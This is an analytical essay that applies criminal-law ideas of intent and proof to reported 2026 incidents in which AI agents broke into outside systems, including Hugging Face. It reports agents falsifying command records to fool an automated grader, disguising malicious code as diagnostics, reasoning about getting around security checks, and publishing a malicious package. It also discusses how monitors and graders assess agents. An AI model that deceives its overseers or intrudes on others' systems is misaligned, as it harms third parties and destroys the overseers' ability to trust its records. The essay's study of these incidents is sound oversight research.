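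The last step fails when someone is wrong about his own guilt. A careful driver who hits a pedestrian may panic and drive away, convinced it was his fault, even though she had stepped out from behind a van.

Even if every inference from flight to guilt holds, it shows only that the person committed the crime, and many crimes have several grades. A driver who ran someone over on purpose and one who did so while racing through a crowded street both have good reason to flee. Flight is some evidence against an innocent accident, but poor evidence of whether the driver sought the harm or only risked it.

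### The altered records in the OpenAI incident

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with the records of what they had done. They had worked out the answers to their tasks improperly and wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and notice. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents in its dataset expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts. Agents developed a way to make the record of a command differ from what had happened, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain results falsified this way.

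The chain from *Myers* gives different answers for the cheating and for the attack on Hugging Face:

| Inference | Cheating on the test | Harming Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| They were trying to conceal something | Strong: they wrote that they wanted to fool the grader | Weak: the false records were not about the attack |
| They concealed it because they knew it was wrong | Strong: they expected the grader to reject it | Weak, for the same reason |
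| Their guilt concerned this wrong | Strong | Very weak: the tampering began before the attack |
| They had in fact done it | Strong: they had the answers | The break-in is certain, an aim to do damage is not |

Agents were developing the tampering methods on July 9 and did not begin extracting Hugging Face's files until July 11, so they could not have been hiding an attack that hadn't happened yet. Like Myers after the Pennsylvania robbery, they were thinking of a different wrong.

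The false results that METR found were also small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". These tests are stronger evidence that the agents were preparing to deceive the grader than that they had already deceived it. METR could not rule out subtler alterations, which would by design be harder to find.

The agents' dealings with Hugging Face itself are better evidence of what they knew and intended toward the company. They often reasoned about getting around automated security checks, both Hugging Face's and OpenAI's, usually because a check was blocking their next action. One agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and labeled it as temporary network diagnostics. That disguise easily passes the third step because it concerned only the intrusion. It supports the conclusion that the agent knew Hugging Face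 would object. It does not show that the agent wanted to damage the company, because an intruder who only wants to read files needs a disguise just as much as one who wants to destroy them.

METR's scan found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people, and the disguised code was among the strongest. METR again used GPT-5.6 Sol for the scan and could not rule out that the model was being deceptive. OpenAI's researchers told METR that they had found nothing notable in their own search for severe deception, which was still under way.

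METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans to what was going on, but none in which an agent tried to. One agent thought about reporting exposed credentials but decided that this wasn't its task, which looks more like indifference than concealment.

The agents seemed to have no interest in altering their chain of thought, although a grader with the full transcript could have read it. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. An investigator would normally trust the log of commands over the agent's commentary, but that order is reversed here because some agents had falsified the log and left the commentary alone.

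### When an agent hides nothing

Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four break-ins, and says it found no attempts to evade oversight. This is reassuring about one kind of danger, since an agent that hides its actions is much harder to stop, but it is much weaker evidence of what Claude knew or wanted.

An agent has a reason to hide something only if it thinks someone will look, they will object, and their objection will matter. A model that believes it is in a simulation has nothing to hide. But an indifferent model wouldn't bother to hide anything either, and a model that meant to do harm might not expect anyone to read a run of nearly 1,900 actions. The OpenAI agents tampered with records because they expected a grader to check them. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude expected a similar check.

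Mythos 5 registered its account with a disposable email address, which would look like concealment in a person because criminals use such addresses to avoid being traced. But Mythos 5 turned to one after it failed to get the phone number it needed for an ordinary address. Under *Myers*, the inference fails at the first step, because the model needed an address whether or not it had anything to hide.

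A fairer test would give the agent a reason to hide what it did. Evaluators could tell it that a reviewer will check whether it stayed within bounds, and give it an easy way to delete part of its log. An agent that deletes the entries about an outside system probably knows it should not have accessed that system. If the agent deletes nothing, its openness is better evidence of an honest mistake than it would be without a reason to hide.

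### A corroboration rule for reasoning text

*Opper* suggests that in AI investigations, no finding about an agent's state of mind should rest only on what the agent wrote or answered. For each element, an investigator should have independent evidence that the agent's words are true, whether they help or hurt the agent. That evidence could be an action that makes sense only if the agent believed what it wrote, or a replay in which changing the relevant fact changes its conduct. More answers from the same model would not count, nor would the opinion of a monitor that read the same text and accepted it as true.

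Under this rule, METR's finding that many agents knew the attack on Hugging Face was out of bounds is fairly well supported. The evidence is mainly what the agents wrote, but the disguised code independently supports the finding, at least for the agent that submitted it. The test card provides some support for the claim that Mythos 5 believed the internet was simulated. The early replays provide some evidence against it, because growing doubt did not reduce the model's attempts. An investigator should therefore leave that claim open.

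This rule will leave many cases unresolved. The early version of Opus 4.6 is one, because the best evidence that it was reckless is a doubt it wrote down, and little besides its own words shows how long the doubt lasted. Replays might settle the matter, but they take time and money, and they are impossible once a developer has retired the model, as happened with OpenAI's research model. The rule will also sometimes protect a guilty agent when the only evidence against it is what it wrote about its own actions.

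The rule should not apply to the decision to stop an agent. If an agent writes that it is about to attack a stranger's server, a monitor should block it at once, because a mistaken block usually just interrupts a task. If the agent writes that the server is only simulated, the monitor should look for other evidence of that before letting the agent continue.

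## How often the sorting goes wrong, and how much proof to require

Corroboration helps only if the people weighing the evidence can tell one state of mind from another. Researchers have tested this under the easiest conditions, by telling people what a fictional wrongdoer was thinking and asking them to pick the culpability level.

### Five versions of John

In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) used 150 three-sentence stories about a man named John who causes harm. Each of the 30 plots had five versions that differed only in the middle sentence. In one plot, John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two bikers crash. In the reckless version, he leaves the planks there because he wants to start his carpentry, although he is aware of a substantial risk that bikers will hit them.

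In the sorting experiment, 201 people each read 30 stories, one from each plot, with the definitions of the levels on the screen. The columns show the correct answer and the rows show what people chose:

| People chose | Purposeful | Knowing | Reckless | Negligent | Blameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | **78%** | 9% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Knowing | 14% | **50%** | 42% | 5% | 1% |
| Reckless | 5% | 30% | **40%** | 31% | 3% |
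| Negligent | 2% | 10% | 12% | **48%** | 8% |
| Blameless | 1% | 2% | 1% | 15% | **88%** |

People did better than the 20 percent they would have gotten right by guessing, but they called the reckless John "knowing" slightly more often than "reckless". Nine criminal law professors who sorted the same stories got 84 percent right, which suggests that training helps a great deal.

Other participants rated how much punishment John deserved. Their ratings for the knowing and reckless versions differed significantly in only six of the 30 plots, and in one of those six they punished the reckless John more. In a further experiment, even the people who sorted best did not clearly punish knowledge more than recklessness. People may therefore missort the two partly because they don't share the Code's view that knowledge is worse.

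In *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), Ginther, Shen and colleagues tried to reduce the confusion by rewording the definitions, which they tested on 1,613 new participants. They removed "consciously disregards" from the definition of recklessness because the phrase also describes someone who knows that harm is coming. With this and other changes, accuracy rose from 40 to 47 percent for recklessness and from 48 to 63 percent for negligence, but fell from 88 to 78 percent for blamelessness.

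Changing the stories helped more. When John realized that harm was "very likely" and acted anyway, 42 percent of people correctly called him reckless. When he realized there was "some risk", 70 percent did. Part of the gain came from making the question easier, since "some risk" is further from practical certainty than "very likely" is. Investigators can't make a real case easier in this way, because they can't choose how large a risk the defendant saw.

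The choice of answers offered also affects how often jurors find knowledge. In *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, Mott and Solomon (2026) told mock jurors about a car thief who fled the police, drove the wrong way down a highway and killed another driver. When the only choices were "knowingly" and "not knowingly", 73 percent chose "knowingly". Only 17 percent chose it when "recklessly" was also an option. Some of that drop came from forcing jurors to choose one answer, but even when they could say yes to both, adding the question about recklessness cut findings of knowledge from 58 to 34 percent. A grader asked only whether an AI agent "knew" it would do harm is therefore likely to say yes too often.

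Most of the stories about John described what he was thinking, but jurors usually have to infer a defendant's thoughts. In *Modeling guilty minds*, 212 people inferred what a suspected smuggler knew from details such as the type of contraband and whether anyone had offered payment. They treated knowledge as a separate category from recklessness, which is more encouraging, but they gave lower risk ratings when they found knowledge than when they found recklessness. Under the Code, knowledge requires awareness of a higher probability than recklessness does, so these people may have had a different distinction in mind.

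### How a bad outcome changes the verdict

The word "intentionally" also causes problems. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, described a company chairman who approves a new program to make money, knowing that it will also harm the environment and saying he doesn't care. In a second version, the program will help the environment, and again he says he doesn't care. In the study, 82 percent of participants said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally.

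The chairman has the same attitude in both stories. Under the Code, he harms the environment knowingly but not purposely. An AI agent that wipes a database because sorting through it would take longer falls into the same category. Most people would probably say the agent wiped the data intentionally, and they might say so even if it had seen only a small risk. Ginther and colleagues describe an experiment in which an employer thought a repair job had a 3 percent chance of electrocuting a worker. When the worker was electrocuted, 35 percent of people said the employer had acted intentionally.

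The size of the harm can also affect the verdict. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, summarize research showing that people blame and punish the same reckless act more when the harm is severe. People infer more carelessness from a worse result, and they also punish a worse result more when they perceive the same level of carelessness. Professional judges seem to be influenced by severity too. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, surveyed 32 French judges and found that they considered a side effect more intentional when it was worse.

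Later experiments make the severity effect look less dependable. Strohmaier and Kneer, in *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, found only limited and inconsistent effects of severity across five experiments with 1,446 people. The wrongdoer's character had a much more consistent effect. Both lay people and legal professionals thought a morally bad company director had acted more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than a good one who caused the same side effect. This is another reason to hide a model's name from graders.

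Investigators can guard against the influence of the outcome by cutting the transcript off before the harm occurs. A grader deciding what Claude Mythos 5 believed when it published its malicious package doesn't need to know that 15 outside systems installed it. What an agent does after the harm can still be good evidence, for example if it tries to undo the damage. The grader could therefore record one judgment before seeing the ending and another after, to show how much the ending changed the result.

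### Blaming a robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people attribute guilty states of mind to machines. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions of the story, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether dry weather made it severe enough to harm people's health or rain removed the danger.

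People were about equally willing to say that each of the three kinds of Jarvis had knowledge. They mostly doubted that any of them wanted to pollute the water. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might say the robot "knew" only as a figure of speech, so they offered milder wordings, such as saying it "had information" about the pollution. People did not prefer these wordings for the robot any more than for the employee.

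But the story told participants "Jarvis knows this", so they may mostly have been repeating what they had read. The experiment shows that people will accept talk of a robot's knowledge, but it doesn't show that they can detect that knowledge. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, also found that people ascribed more mental states and more blame to AI systems they considered more sophisticated. People might therefore be more willing to attribute knowledge to an agent that reasons in fluent English than to one that runs the same commands without comment.

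Surprisingly, people blamed the robot less when its fertilizer made people ill than when rain prevented the harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after a real disaster, people want to find a human to hold responsible, so they play down the machine's guilt. If so, after a serious AI incident, some reviewers may let the model off lightly because they are angry with the company. Asking separately about the model's state of mind and the company's responsibility should help.

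### Language models as judges

Language models now do much of this grading, as they did for both Anthropic and METR in the 2026 investigations.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was, which was legally irrelevant, and in whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. This is a good sign for consistency, but the model did not have to work out what somebody had intended.

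Wu and Dreher (2026) came closer to that question in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. They asked five models to rate the character and motives of a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They then compared the models' ratings with those of 867 people.

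The models broadly agreed with people about which choices showed good character, but they rated motives much more favorably. On six-point scales, their average ratings were 1.13 points higher than people's for the physician's wish to help others, 0.91 points lower for self-interest and 1.07 points lower for hostility. In one of the two human samples, people rated the wish to help no higher in a physician who reported the fraud than in one who stayed silent, but every model rated it higher in the one who reported, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

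A grader can therefore agree with people about how bad an act was but disagree about why someone did it. Nobody knows the fictional physician's real motives, so people may have been too suspicious. Still, a model with this charitable slant would tend to miss purposeful harm when grading an AI agent. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were older than the ones investigators used in 2026, so the size of the slant may have changed.

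To measure a grader's accuracy, evaluators need transcripts for which they already know the answer, since human opinion is often wrong too. They could instruct one agent to destroy a company's records, instruct another to free disk space as fast as possible, and falsely assure a third that the folder held only scratch files. They would then remove these messages and ask the grader to sort the transcripts, which would produce a table of errors like the one for John. The table would probably overstate the grader's accuracy, because a purpose that comes from an instruction may be easier to spot than one that developed in training.

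### What the label "purposeful" is worth

People sorted John's purposeful acts fairly well, so a verdict of "purposeful" may seem safe to rely on. That depends on how common purposeful harm is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 harmful AI incidents are purposeful and the other 980 are reckless, and that graders make mistakes at the same rates as the people who sorted John. They will correctly label about 16 of the purposeful incidents:

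0.78 × 20 ≈ 16

They will also label 49 of the reckless ones purposeful:

0.05 × 980 = 49

Only about 24 percent of the incidents labeled "purposeful" would really be purposeful. If a second grader made independent mistakes and also said "purposeful", the odds would improve to about 5 to 1, or 83 percent:

(20 / 980) × (0.78 / 0.05)² ≈ 5

However, two copies of the same model won't make independent mistakes. Two different graders won't either if the same self-serving passage in the agent's reasoning misleads them both.

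### Proof beyond a reasonable doubt

Criminal courts deal with the risk of error by demanding strong proof. In *In re Winship* (1970), a New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's purse. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that guilt had to be more likely than not, and the judge acknowledged that the evidence might not have met the criminal standard. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact necessary to a crime, and that this applies to children accused of crimes too. Prosecutors must also prove any required state of mind to this standard.

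The Court reasoned that a convicted person loses his liberty and his good name, and that the public must be able to trust courts not to condemn innocent people. Justice Harlan, who agreed with the decision, added that any standard of proof reflects a view about which mistakes are worse. He wrote that American society considers it far worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go free.

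Appeals courts apply a more lenient standard to the evidence. In *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), a man whom a judge had convicted of first-degree murder for shooting a woman argued that the prosecution hadn't proved premeditation. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether "any rational trier of fact" could have found him guilty beyond a reasonable doubt, taking the evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution. It upheld the conviction, partly because he admitted firing several shots into the ground and reloading before he killed her. The prosecution did not have to rule out every other explanation, a requirement the International Court of Justice does impose for genocidal intent.

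Appeals courts defer to jurors partly because jurors, unlike appeals judges, saw the witnesses testify. Outside reviewers have less reason to defer to an AI company's first account of an incident, because they can read the same transcripts and sometimes rerun the model. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the four break-ins. METR can therefore decide for itself what the evidence proves, instead of asking only whether a reasonable investigator could have agreed with Anthropic.

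### Calculating a threshold

Harlan's point about the costs of mistakes leads to a formula. Let p be the probability that a harm was purposeful. A false alarm, which treats a harm as purposeful when it wasn't, costs F. A miss, which fails to treat a purposeful harm as purposeful, costs M. Treating the harm as purposeful is worthwhile when its expected cost is lower than that of the alternative:

(1 − p) × F < p × M

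Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91 percent. Courts generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt.

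For an AI company, the threshold depends on what it plans to do. The costs below are invented:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one run | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Retrain the model | $4 million | $8 million | 33% |
| Withdraw the model | $300 million | $200 million | 60% |

Stopping a run by mistake wastes some computing and an engineer's time, while failing to stop a harmful run lets the agent finish the damage. At a 24 percent chance of purpose, the figure above for one grader's label, the company should stop the run but should not withdraw the model or retrain it to remove a harmful purpose. At 83 percent, the figure for two independent graders, it should do all three.

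The agent's state of mind hardly matters, though, to the decision to stop a run. An agent about to wipe a database through carelessness needs stopping too, so the monitor should use the probability of serious harm from any cause. State of mind matters most for retraining, because after a false alarm the company pays to train the model not to want harm, while its real fault, ignoring risks, remains.

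Withdrawing a model has the highest threshold in the table, but only because of the costs chosen. If the model had access to power stations and a miss would cost $2.7 billion, the threshold would fall to 10 percent:

$300 million / ($300 million + $2.7 billion) = 0.10

Withdrawing a model also does less harm if the company can reverse it. A company that keeps a copy can keep running replays and restore the model to users if the replays clear it.

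### The case against low thresholds

The formula omits the effect of false alarms on the people who receive them. At a 1 percent threshold, the weakest alarms are wrong 99 times out of 100. Those 99 mistakes cost $19,800, just under the cost of one miss, so the formula counts them as worthwhile. But an engineer who has dismissed 99 false alarms may not read the next one. If that one is real, the cost of missing it is added to the $19,800 already spent.

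Mistakes in retraining can also make a model harder to investigate, besides wasting money. If a grader decided that a harm was purposeful by reading the agent's reasoning, training the model to avoid that verdict may teach it to write more innocent-sounding reasoning while doing the same things.

Wrong labels also make people stop trusting the label. Suppose a company calls a harm "purposeful" whenever the probability that it was purposeful passes 33 percent. Most readers will take the word to mean roughly what it means in court, but in borderline cases it will be wrong about two times out of three. After the company has withdrawn a few such findings, readers may disregard one backed by strong evidence.

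Investigators can avoid much of this by reporting a probability for each level instead of a single label. For an agent that deleted a company's records, they might report a 10 percent chance of purpose, 15 percent knowledge, 40 percent recklessness, 30 percent negligence and 5 percent accident. Each reader can then apply a threshold that suits the decision. Someone who only needs to know whether the agent was at least reckless can add the first three and get 65 percent.

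Anthropic's assessment of the break-ins has nothing this specific. Anthropic rated aspects of each model's conduct on a color scale from red to green, and called the ratings a subjective assessment of how worrying the conduct was. It gave an orange rating to some results from the models' internal activity that "weakly" suggested a problem. The color doesn't show whether Anthropic thought the problem was moderate or thought there was only weak evidence of a serious one.

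The probabilities may be guesses that look like measurements. Investigators could check them on transcripts with known answers. About one in ten of the incidents they give a 10 percent chance of purpose should turn out to be purposeful. Until someone has done this, it is more honest to give a range than a single figure, and a range is often precise enough. If the chance of purpose is between 5 and 20 percent, a company with a 60 percent threshold for withdrawing the model doesn't need a more exact figure.
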